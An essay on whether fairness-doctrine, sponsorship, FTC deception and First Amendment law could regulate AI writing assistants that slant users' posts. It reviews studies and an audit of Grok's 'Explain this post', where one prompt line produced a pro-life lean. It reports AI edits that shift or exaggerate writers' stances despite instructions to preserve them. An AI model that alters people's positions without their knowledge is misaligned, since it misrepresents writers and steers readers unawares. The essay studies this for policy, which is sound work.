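# What the fairness doctrine and covert advertising law suggest for regulating AI-mediated slant

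## What AI-mediated slant is and which rules might reach it

Social networks, email programs and word processors now include AI systems that redraft, summarise or explain what people write to one another. These systems can change the position a text takes as well as its wording. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user who mildly favours AI in schools writes that "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students", then clicks a button marked "Improve my post". The new version opens with "Let's embrace the potential of AI to personalize learning" and goes on to mention revolutionising education. The user finds it more engaging and publishes it. The post still favours AI in schools, but a cautious statement has become a call to action, and readers will take the enthusiasm for the user's own.

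The example is invented, but LinkedIn offered a real tool of this kind, for improving posts, for more than two years. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, the company once promoted its "rewrite with AI" button on every post. At the end of July 2026, LinkedIn announced that it was removing the tool, alongside measures against low-quality AI text. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the replacement proofreads posts without changing the user's voice. Even this narrower tool may not be neutral. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI models alter a text's meaning even when told to correct only its grammar.

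The button is an example of AI-mediated editing, in which an AI system drafts, rewrites, summarises or adds context to what one person says to others. Slant is a consistent shift of texts toward one side of a contested question. An assistant that made supporters and opponents alike sound surer would intensify a debate without slanting it. Röttger and colleagues found an effect of that sort among British writers, who seemed more extreme with AI help than without it. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that AI edits moved posts, on average, toward one side of a topic, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. Both effects can occur in one edit. We can't tell which is at work in the schools example without seeing what the same button does to a post against AI in schools.

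### Unintended, designed and paid slant

Unintended slant comes from training. A language model learns from large amounts of text and usually also from people's ratings of its answers, and either stage can introduce a slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues told models from five families to preserve the voice and meaning of each post, but the models still shifted the posts, mostly in similar directions. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data may be the reason. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, had already warned that a model could be "opinionated by accident".

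Designed slant results from a choice by the developer or the platform. The best-documented case is on the social network X, where an "Explain this post" button has the chatbot Grok write context for other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues used X's published instructions for Grok to rerun the feature on posts about abortion, and Grok's context backed pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline that calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", the lean was no longer statistically significant. Those words don't mention abortion. X chose the instruction, but the experiment cannot show whether anyone there foresaw or wanted this result, so a rule based on intent would have to specify whether choosing the instruction is enough or whether X must also have foreseen or wanted the slant.

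Paid slant is slant that a third party has bought. Jakesch and colleagues wrote that commercial and political groups might use writing assistants to spread a favourable view of a product or a policy, and that the companies running the assistants might sell them that influence. They did not report a case of this happening.

The distinction between unintended and designed slant can change over time. If a developer's own tests reveal a slant that nobody intended, and the developer releases the model anyway, it has decided to keep that slant. Whether that decision is enough for liability depends on the rule.

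### Who is unaware of what

A writer who clicks "improve" can read the new text before posting it, but cannot see a slant that appears only across many people's posts. Reading the text over is also a weak check. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit an AI-generated paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and the writers changed it only 23% of the time. A follow-up experiment added pop-up warnings, some of which said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers edited no more often and liked the AI text no less. The stakes were low for these paid participants, and people writing under their own names may take more care. Still, the result suggests that rules relying on a general warning may do little.

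People can miss even a strong slant in an AI writing assistant. Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave two-thirds of them suggestions from an assistant set to argue one side. When the assistant argued against the writer's own view, 52% of writers still agreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, and 30% disagreed. When it supported the writer's view, only 10% disagreed. In two later experiments with 2,582 participants in total, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues again found that most participants were unaware of the bias (*Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, 2025). Jakesch and colleagues call the influence of such assistants "latent persuasion". In ordinary persuasion someone composes a message for an audience, whereas these tools make some opinions easier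 to write than others, perhaps without their makers knowing.

Readers know even less than writers, because they see a post under a colleague's name, often with no sign that an AI system helped write it. Writer and reader can both be unaware that the improved post leans one way. If the writer notices the lean and accepts it, only the reader doesn't know about it. With X's button, the reader asks for the explanation and knows that a machine wrote it, but the person who wrote the post may never learn what context Grok attached. Readers could look up Grok's published instructions, but few are likely to do so, and fewer would guess from them which way the answers lean on abortion.

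Slant is easier to deal with in an openly partisan newspaper, which publishes under its own name, because readers who know its politics can discount what it prints. The same is more or less true of a chatbot that a user asks for its opinion, since the user knows where the answer came from. AI-mediated editing, however, puts the slant into the words of somebody the reader may know and trust. Users also cannot find the slant by questioning the model. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested gave favourable statements about atheism when asked for a view, yet tended to edit other people's posts against it.

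### The older rules and the agencies behind them

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, administers much of the older US law on one-sided or hidden persuasion. Broadcasters need a licence, and the Communications Act of 1934 lets the agency tie licences to the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". A station that breaks the rules can be fined, have difficulty renewing its licence or, in serious cases, lose it. The same act denies the agency any power to censor. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission’s (FCC’s) Authority Over Broadcasters’ Programming* (2025) describes four FCC policies that are relevant to slant, one of which has since been abandoned.

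The fairness doctrine, since abandoned, imposed a balance duty, a legal duty to give opposing views a fair hearing. Stations had to cover controversial issues of public importance and give reasonable opportunities for contrasting viewpoints. This type of duty applies to what was broadcast, whatever the reason for it, so a version for AI could in principle reach unintended slant as well as the other kinds. The equal opportunities rule, often called equal time, is narrower. A station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime must offer the same to that candidate's rivals, with exemptions for news programmes. The rule concerns access for candidates, so most slant on issues would fall outside it.

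The ban on news distortion covers deliberate falsification of reports about a significant event. The FCC requires evidence from outside the broadcast, such as instructions from management or signs of bribery, and showing that the station should have known a report was false is not enough. Designed slant fits this rule best, since a platform's prompt is a written instruction. The rule would not reach unintended slant, and it very likely would not reach a developer who found a slant in testing and left it alone. The sponsorship rules require stations to tell their audience when someone has paid for material on air, so they would reach only paid slant.

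None of these rules binds a writing assistant today. Its maker needs no broadcast licence, so the FCC has no licence to attach a duty to.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gets its power from the FTC Act, not from licensing. Section 5 of the act bans unfair or deceptive business practices across most of the economy. According to the FTC's summary of the act, the agency can investigate companies, write rules that define particular practices as deceptive, and seek money for injured consumers. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choices. Leaving out a fact can be enough to make a practice deceptive. An advertisement that passes for independent opinion is a familiar example of deception, and the closest one to paid slant.

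The FTC (2026) has also proposed to treat hidden ideological aims in AI outputs as deception. It targets what legal commentators call steering, which means altering a system's outputs toward an aim that users do not expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency is concerned with intentional design choices, not errors that stem from the limits of the technology, so the proposal seems aimed at designed slant. It is less clear whom the proposal would protect. The person who clicks "improve my post" is plainly a consumer of the tool, but the stranger who reads the result has bought nothing from the company and relied on none of its promises.

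A last group of rules forbids techniques that work below awareness. The classic example is the subliminal message, an image or sound too brief or faint to notice consciously. US broadcasting policy discourages such messages, and the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques. Readers can see the words of an edited post, so these rules might cover it only if "below awareness" refers to the influence behind the words rather than the words themselves.

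### Six questions to put to each rule

A rule made for television stations or advertisers may have the right aim but still fail for practical reasons when applied to a writing assistant. Six questions help identify where it would fail.

1. What triggers the rule? A candidate's appearance on air is easy to recognise. A "contested question" in a private user's post is harder, and somebody has to decide which questions count.
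2. What does it require: balance, disclosure, or only that the company refrain from something? An editing tool could also owe a duty of fidelity, meaning that the edited text keeps the position its author took.
3. Who would detect a breach? Viewers could complain about a broadcast they had all seen. No single user sees enough edits to notice an average shift.
4. What counts as proof? Some rules look only at the output. Others need evidence of intent or payment, which usually sits inside the company.
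5. What is the sanction, and does the agency in fact impose it?
6. What else does the rule cause? A company might stop its assistant from touching political posts at all. Corrections have costs too: when Röttger and colleagues filtered AI drafts to reduce the exaggeration of writers' views, the drafts also came across as less clear, and fewer writers preferred them.

### How US courts review rules on speech

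The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and it limits every American rule described above. Courts first decide which level of review applies to a rule. That level determines how strong the government's reason must be and how closely the rule must fit it.

Courts apply strict review, the hardest standard to pass, to most laws that single out speech for its subject or viewpoint. The government must show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work, and few laws survive. A law that ordered writing assistants to add the other side to every post on abortion would probably face strict review, because officials could enforce it only by judging what each post said.

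Under intermediate review, the government needs an important reason and a reasonably close fit, though the rule need not be the mildest one possible. Courts use it for rules that apply whatever the speaker's message, such as limits on noise, and for many restrictions on truthful advertising. Broadcasting has its own test at about this level, under which restrictions on content must be narrowly tailored to a substantial government interest, according to the Congressional Research Service. Judges have tolerated more regulation of broadcasting because more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies. The Supreme Court relied on that scarcity, which does not affect writing assistants, when it upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969.

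The lightest of these standards applies to some compelled disclosures, in which the law makes a business state a fact it would rather leave out. If the statement is purely factual and uncontroversial and concerns the company's own goods or services, courts ask little more than whether the requirement reasonably serves an aim such as preventing deception and whether the burden is modest. A notice beside the button saying that the tool may change the strength of an opinion has a fair chance of qualifying. Requiring the same words on the user's finished post would be harder to defend, because a private person's political opinion is not an advertisement. An order to announce that an assistant "leans left" would be even harder to defend as uncontroversial fact.

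Misleading commercial claims have no First Amendment protection, and Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to defend its steering proposal on that ground. The firm expects AI companies to answer that deciding how a model responds is an editorial judgement, much like choosing what to print.

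## How AI editing shifts the position of a text

To apply any of these rules to a writing assistant, an agency would first have to show that the assistant slants texts. Tsirtsis and colleagues devised a test in which they gave nine language models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families the same editing tasks, scored each text before and after editing, and checked whether the scores shifted in one direction.

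### Measuring the shift

The human texts came from two public collections. One holds Twitter posts on abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other holds single sentences from the web about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Abortion appears in both, so there are 13 topics. The models received ordinary requests, such as "Improve the following post", to improve the posts and turn the sentences into posts. They also had instructions to be clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning".

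The researchers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used five embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the lists for human texts labelled "in favour" and, separately, for those labelled "against", then measured which average a new text was closer to. The combined score agreed with the labels for about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the web sentences.

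The bias of a single edit is the edited text's score minus the original's. One wry post with the hashtag "#feminist", about seeming ugly for wanting a better world, scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B's version opened with "I'm proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive" and scored 0.965, a bias of +0.261. Directional bias is the average of these differences over many posts. The researchers balanced posts for and against each topic, so an assistant that strengthened the stance of both sides equally would have a directional bias near zero.

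Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, moved the Twitter posts toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them toward "against". All six shifts were statistically significant. The other models gave broadly similar results, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant shift. The shifts don't consistently favour one party, since Gemma's edits made posts more favourable to both Clinton and Trump. Part of the effect may come from a general tendency to make prose more upbeat, which would help whichever side is praising something.

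These averages exclude edits that switched a post to the opposite side. The researchers counted these flips separately because they assumed that few people would publish the result. The table shows how often flips occurred with Gemma 3 12B and with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | Luna: for to against | Luna: against to for |
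|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Luna flipped far fewer posts than Gemma, but on most of these topics the flips went in the same direction. Some flips happen because the edit removes sarcasm. One Twitter user mocked alarm about ice cracking in summer and added the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". Ministral 3 8B turned this into an earnest post about thinning Arctic ice with the hashtag "#ClimateAction", and the score rose from 0.207 to 0.974. A climate sceptic would surely notice that edit, but people are likely to publish edits that cause smaller shifts.

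No human readers rated the edited posts, so polished prose might have scored as favourable for reasons unrelated to opinion. A uniform error would not explain why edits moved posts against atheism, or why posts that switched sides on the death penalty moved toward opposition. The researchers also added a political identity to Gemma's instructions, in steps from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent. As the added sentence became more conservative, the lean in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. The score therefore does respond to political content, and the result also shows that one sentence users never see is enough to design a slant.

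Asking a model for its opinions is an unreliable way to predict how it will slant its edits. Each model also wrote its own statements on the topics, and the position of those statements correlated moderately (0.41) with the bias of its edits, accounting for about a sixth of the variation. On atheism, the models' statements and edits leaned in opposite directions, so a regulator who relied on a political questionnaire would have got the direction of the slant wrong.

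### From single edits to a whole network

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a shift of even a few hundredths on each post can grow as people respond to one another's edited posts. To work out by how much, they adapted a standard model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

In the original model, everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people form a new opinion by mixing their starting opinion with the average opinion of those they follow. The weight on the starting opinion is λ (lambda), their stubbornness. At λ = 1 nobody changes their opinion, and at λ = 0 people adopt that average.

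The new version puts an AI system between writer and reader. If a writer's opinion is x, readers see mx + (1 − m)ν, where m is the weight given to the writer's opinion and ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one position that editing leaves unchanged. A smaller m moves the text closer to ν. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion who influences everyone in the network.

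Editing everyone's starting opinion once would move the average by (1 − m) times the gap between ν and the average starting opinion. This is the one-off bias. The long-run shift in people's actual opinions is then:

long-run shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

The formula assumes that everyone uses the AI, that everyone is equally stubborn, and that each person exerts as much total influence as they receive.

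Suppose that λ is 0.3, m is 0.8, the AI's neutral point is 0.70 and the average starting opinion is 0.45. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so readers see an average of 0.50. After one round the average opinion is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.485. People then write from that new position, the AI edits their posts again, and the average rises to about 0.505. The steps get smaller and the average settles near 0.53. This matches the formula, which gives a factor of 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, and a long-run shift of about 0.08. Without the AI the average would have stayed at 0.45, so the editing has moved the population from slightly against a proposal to slightly in favour.

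Amplification depends heavily on users' stubbornness, λ. If m is 0.8, the factor exceeds 1 only when λ is below about 0.44. At λ = 0.1 it is 3.2, while at λ = 0.6 it is 0.6 and the network dampens the bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues tried a range of values for λ but did not estimate it for the users of any platform, so we can't use the formula to determine which case applies to LinkedIn or X.

They also ran simulations on real networks, and the largest set of results came from about 81,000 Twitter accounts with 1.7 million follower links. In these runs, only some users let the AI edit their posts, and the edits matched the shifts measured for Gemma 3 12B. When 60% of users adopted the AI, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias. Opinion moved furthest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

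The figure of 8.9 comes from a model, not a field measurement. It is also a ratio, so the shift can still be small if the AI's bias is tiny. The researchers used real follower links but drew the starting opinions and stubbornness at random. They also had every adopter use the same AI. Assistants with opposite leans might partly cancel each other out, though the nine AI models they tested mostly lean the same way.

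### The audit of X's "Explain this post"

To audit X's button, the clearest case of designed slant, Tsirtsis and colleagues took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts that were still online, each from a different account. They put each post into X's published prompt for the feature and sent it to Grok five times, with web search and X search on. Every answer contained three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, labelled each claim as favouring abortion, opposing it or neutral.

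When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers estimate that Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38), a gap they call the support bias. The gap in opposition was only 4 points, so most of the lean came from differences in support.

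X's prompt contains four guidelines on good answers, and the team reran the test with each one left out in turn. The guideline on relevant and surprising context made Grok's claims more neutral, while the one on scientific studies made them less neutral. Only the guideline on "truthful and based insights" ("based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's views) had a strongly lopsided effect. It led to more pro-life claims and fewer of both other kinds, and it accounted for 0.20 of the 0.24.

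The lean largely disappeared when the researchers removed the guideline and kept the posts the same, which suggests that it did not arise just because the pro-life posts in the sample were easier to support with facts. The audit is still limited because the posts date from 2016 and concern one topic, and because the researchers queried Grok through its developer interface instead of the button on X. The audit also depended on X having published its prompt. If the prompt had been secret, outsiders could still have measured the lean, but they could not have traced it to a sentence that X had written.

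### Exaggeration without a side

AI can also misstate a writer's position without favouring either side. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stance Drift*. They gave a model a debating proposition and one of five positions, from "Agree strongly" through "Neutral" to "Disagree strongly", and had it write a short argument expressing that position. In a separate call, they had the same model read the argument and pick the position it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each position on 112 propositions and counted how often the model picked the original position.

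With the default prompts, GPT-4.1 scored highest of the nine models at 68.6%, GPT-5.4 scored 59.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lowest at 43.8%. Random guessing would score 20%. The models preserved moderate views least often. GPT-5.4 preserved strong agreement more than 99% of the time, but plain agreement only about 15% of the time and plain disagreement no more often than that. It usually turned mild views into strong ones on the same side. This polarisation was the most common type of error in seven of the nine models and made up about four-fifths of GPT-5.4's errors. Under 2% of GPT-5.4's results were complete reversals.

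When AI editing makes mild views sound extreme, it is mainly a failure of fidelity to the writer, and a rule against one-way slant would miss it. If edits make both mild supporters and mild opponents of a fuel tax sound extreme, the average position may not move, but both groups have been misrepresented.

The test differs from ordinary editing because the model starts from a label and has no human text to preserve. Part of the error also comes from how the model reads the arguments. Liu and colleagues asked nine people to judge 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether to abandon AI. The people saw plain disagreement where the model read strong disagreement, so the model had exaggerated when reading those arguments, not when writing them. However, most of the people judged that each of the 20 arguments meant to express plain agreement with abandoning AI actually opposed it.

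Most of the remedies the team tried made little difference. The best results came when they told GPT-5.4 to review its work as an impartial third party and gave it more time to reason. This combination raised preservation to 77.5%, but it also made the model worse at preserving neutral positions.

Röttger and colleagues found the same exaggeration with human readers. More than 10,000 people in the UK rated paragraphs without knowing that AI had helped with some of them. On scales from 0 to 100, AI assistance made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education bracket were also about five times as great with AI assistance. The distortion persisted when the AI rewrote a full paragraph, but it was weaker than when the AI worked from only a rating or a few bullet points. The political propositions were balanced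 between left and right, so these figures measure exaggeration, not a lean toward either party.

Writers preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. Yet when asked in the abstract, most did not want AI to make their politics look more extreme. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Having it produce several drafts and choosing the one closest to the writer's predicted stance cut the exaggeration by 55%, but writers then preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. A company that competes for users therefore has little reason to use this method.

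In a game with real money, readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, and they gave 1.6 pence more to writers who had AI help. AI text also moved readers' views 1.4 points further toward its position on a 100-point scale. This persuasive advantage doubled to 2.9 points where the AI had changed the writer's image the most, and was not significant where the image had changed little. The texts that most misrepresent their authors thus seem to persuade best, although the comparison can't fully separate distortion from better writing, since clarity was one of the things the AI changed.

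### Effects on the writer

Slanted assistance can also change the writer's own views. In an early experiment, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an assistant that completed their sentences. The assistant used GPT-3, which the researchers gave hidden instructions about which side to argue. At first the model tended to agree with writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as unassisted writers to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the opinion it argued for.

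Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to topics such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. After writing, people stated their position on a scale from 1 to 5. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that those who had used a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who had not, a difference of about an eighth of the full range. The shift appeared even among people who had not accepted any suggestions. The assistant also had more influence than the same suggestions presented as static text, so reading the arguments explains only part of the shift.

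For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what they thought. Writers then judged the suggestion and built on it instead of looking for their own ideas. A subject was more likely to appear in the final essay if a suggestion had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could have changed any word.

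These assistants were designed to argue one side, and Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to see what was possible. The half-point shift therefore shows what a company could do with designed or paid slant, not the effect of an ordinary tool with a slight unintended lean. Maurice Jakesch and Mor Naaman worked on all three studies, so replication by other researchers would be valuable.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The pop-up notices that Röttger and colleagues tested also failed, so warnings were ineffective both for what people come to believe and for what they are willing to publish. Both teams used general cautions. A notice showing writers how far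 a particular edit had moved their post might work better, because it would give them something specific to correct.

### When AI rephrasing helped

Other experiments found benefits from AI help in political conversation. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment that paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for online chats. In some chats, GPT-3 offered one partner alternative wordings that restated the other person's point, acknowledged their right to a different view, or were simply more polite. Users could send a suggestion, edit it or keep their original message, and they accepted suggestions about two-thirds of the time.

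The suggestions mainly benefited the other person in the conversation. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher and were 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' right to argue their case. The second effect rose to about 6 points when the chat ran to its full length. Views on gun policy changed no more than in chats without AI. When the researchers contacted participants again almost three months later, they found no trace of the improvements.

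Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, let 711 people move between chat rooms while they discussed divisive topics. When AI suggestions took account of what others in the room thought, people with different opinions became less likely to separate into different rooms. Suggestions based only on the user's own position had no such effect, and neither did giving people the same advice in written instructions to follow on their own.

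These results contradict any claim that AI editing always pushes people toward a political position, though they do not show that the rephrased messages were free of slant. Argyle and colleagues checked that the AI kept messages on the same subjects, such as background checks or school safety, but a message can stay on its subject and still take a softer or firmer position. Their assistant was also more limited than a button marked "improve", since it was instructed to make messages more courteous and offered a choice of wordings. A rule that discouraged companies from touching political messages at all would unfortunately discourage tools like this too.

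### Evidence from real platforms and elections

None of these studies measured a change of opinion among ordinary users of a live platform. The experiments on writers used custom websites and paid participants, and the editing tests fed old posts to models without showing the results to anyone. Nobody has yet measured how the modest, unintended slant of a commercial tool affects what real users believe months later.

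The evidence for a link to voting is weaker still, because the experiments recorded opinions on issues, and people can change their mind on an issue without changing their vote. Naaman was making a point about close margins, not reporting a finding about AI, when he told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Tsirtsis and colleagues think the gap in evidence also weakens the case for applying existing EU law, and they call for a large user study on a real platform. LinkedIn's rewriting button, now discontinued, would have been an obvious place to run such a study.

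## The fairness doctrine and other duties to present both sides

A duty to present both sides does not depend on intent, so it is an obvious candidate for regulating AI-mediated editing, where most of the shifts researchers have measured seem unintended. The United States imposed such a duty on radio and television from 1949 to 1987, and Britain still does.

### From a ban on opinion to a duty of balance

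The fairness doctrine replaced a stricter rule that barred broadcasters from advocacy. In the late 1930s the Boston radio station WAAB belonged to the Yankee Network, a regional chain that criticised President Roosevelt's New Deal and broadcast editorials urging listeners to vote for particular candidates. When WAAB's licence came up for renewal in 1939, a rival called Mayflower Broadcasting applied for it. The FCC rejected Mayflower's application for misrepresentation but also examined WAAB's editorials. The agency declared in its 1941 decision that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate", and the Yankee Network kept the licence only because it had promised to stop the editorials.

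Stations responded by avoiding opinion altogether. Samples and Matzko (2020) write in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* that the FCC had realised by the end of the decade that its ruling was suppressing political speech. The FCC's 1949 report, *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, allowed owners to air their own views as part of a wider presentation of opinion. The report also set out the fairness doctrine's two duties: to give a reasonable share of airtime to controversial issues of public importance, and to give contrasting views a reasonable chance to be heard. Stations chose the issues, speakers and format. They did not have to give each side equal time, and could answer a one-sided programme with a different programme later.

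The FCC added firmer obligations in the 1960s. From 1963, a station that had sold airtime to one side of an issue had to give the other side free airtime if its spokesmen could not pay. Under the personal-attack rule, a station that broadcast an attack on someone's honesty or character while discussing a controversial issue had to notify that person and offer time to reply. The political-editorial rule gave a similar right to the opponents of any candidate a station endorsed. These rules were easier to apply than the general duty because it was clear when they applied and who was entitled to airtime.

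### One complaint from start to finish

The FCC relied on complaints rather than monitoring broadcasts for balance. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) traces how one complaint was handled. In September 1979 the CBS programme *30 Minutes* carried a ten-minute report on motorcycle safety. Ed Armstrong, an officer of the motorcyclists' organisation Abate, thought the report unfair to opponents of compulsory helmets and asked CBS for a chance to reply. CBS answered two months later that the report was accurate and objective, and forwarded his letter to a programme that aired viewers' comments.

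Abate complained to the FCC in January 1980 and over the next few months sent it a transcript, press cuttings, legislative testimony and letters of support. CBS offered Armstrong a 45-second recording but did not promise to broadcast it, and he refused. In September 1980, almost a year after the programme, the FCC asked CBS to respond. The network's lawyers argued that helmets were only a sub-issue of motorcycle safety, that this was not a controversial issue of public importance, that Abate had not shown imbalance across CBS's overall programming, and that the report had included both sides in any case.

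The FCC found for CBS in April 1981. It counted 30 seconds in favour of helmets and 15 against, and could not say that CBS was unreasonable to believe it had presented both sides. The count did not reflect who was speaking. A respected engineer who had held the motorcycle speed record argued for helmets, and an unnamed motorcyclist argued against them. FCC officials avoided judging the quality of each side's presentation because they thought this would intrude on the editor's job.

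Most complaints ended much sooner. FCC staff filed about half of all letters without replying and answered about half of the rest with a five-page form. Complainants who received the form had to identify the broadcast and the issue, explain why the issue was controversial and important, summarise the views aired, and give grounds for thinking that the station had not presented contrasting views elsewhere. Giving those grounds required following the station's output over a substantial period, and the FCC would not make stations hand over records of past programmes. "Of course we make it tough," the official in charge of enforcement told Rowan. The agency feared that stations would switch to bland programming if they had to answer every complaint.

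When a complaint succeeded, the usual remedy was airtime for the other side. In 1980 the San Francisco station KKHI ran 135 advertisements for a ballot measure to repeal rent control and apparently aired nothing against it. After the FCC demanded an explanation, KKHI gave the measure's opponents 42 free spots and scheduled further replies before the vote. In other cases the FCC put a letter of admonition in the station's file for officials to consider at licence renewal. Rowan thought these letters mattered only if another serious offence had already put the licence at risk.

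### How often stations lost

The FCC recorded 49,801 fairness complaints in the fiscal years 1973 to 1976. It asked stations to respond to about four in every thousand and ruled against them in about one in every thousand. In fiscal 1980 it recorded around 10,300 complaints, made 28 inquiries and issued six admonitions. In 1981 there were 5,932 complaints and three rulings against stations. All three involved a failure to properly identify a sponsor, and none was based on imbalance alone. One of the stations, in Bakersfield, California, had shown a pro-nuclear film three times without telling viewers that Mobil Oil had paid for it.

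These figures understate the already small chance that a complaint would succeed. According to Rowan, 80 to 90% of the "complaints" were telephone calls, which had no effect unless the caller followed up with documents. The D.C. Circuit (1979), the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to the FCC, gave a much lower total of about 2,400 complaints for fiscal 1973, and stations had to respond to 94 of them (4%). That total is roughly what one would expect if it excluded the calls. On the same basis, a letter in the mid-1970s had perhaps a one-in-100 to one-in-200 chance of producing a ruling against the station. Individuals without a lawyer had almost no chance. Only three individuals got as far as a ruling in 1981, and all three were lawyers.

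The FCC never fined a station for breaching the general doctrine, although it could issue fines under the personal-attack rule. It came closest to taking away a licence for unfairness in the Brandywine-Main Line Radio case, which concerned WXUR, a station in Media, Pennsylvania, owned by a group led by the conservative preacher Carl McIntire. The group had won permission to buy the station by promising to obey the fairness doctrine, and then shut out opposing views. The FCC refused to renew the licence in 1970. A divided appeals court upheld the decision in 1972, but relied on the group's misrepresentation of its plans. In the other well-known case, the television station WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, excluded supporters of racial integration during the civil rights struggle. The FCC wanted to let WLBT keep its licence, but the appeals court overruled it.

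### Complaints as a political weapon

A station could avoid a ruling by giving airtime to whoever demanded it, or by dropping the disputed programme. The doctrine could therefore affect stations that never appeared in the FCC's statistics. *"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998), which relies largely on a 1975 book by the former CBS News president Fred Friendly, describes how the Democrats exploited this. While the Senate was considering the nuclear test-ban treaty, a committee that the Democrats had set up and funded demanded free time whenever a conservative broadcaster attacked the treaty. For the 1964 election, the party monitored right-wing radio and gave supporters a kit on how to claim time. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, later said that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to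 continue.

By election day the campaign had sent 1,035 letters to stations and, according to Hazlett and Sosa, obtained 1,678 hours of free airtime. Samples and Matzko report about 1,700 free broadcasts, which would total only about 425 hours if each lasted 15 minutes, a common length for such programmes. One of the complaints led to *Red Lion*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the doctrine. The evangelist Billy James Hargis had attacked the journalist Fred Cook on air over Cook's book criticising Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate. The Democrats had ordered 50,000 copies of the book in advance, and they told Cook about the broadcast and helped him complain. Most stations that carried Hargis later dropped him.

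There is better evidence of what the Democrats intended than of what they achieved. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 and Johnson won by a landslide, so radio replies are unlikely to have decided either result. Samples and Matzko call the wider campaign against conservative radio the most successful episode of US government censorship in half a century. But it also included tax audits of the broadcasters, and nobody can say how many stations would have dropped their programmes over fairness complaints alone.

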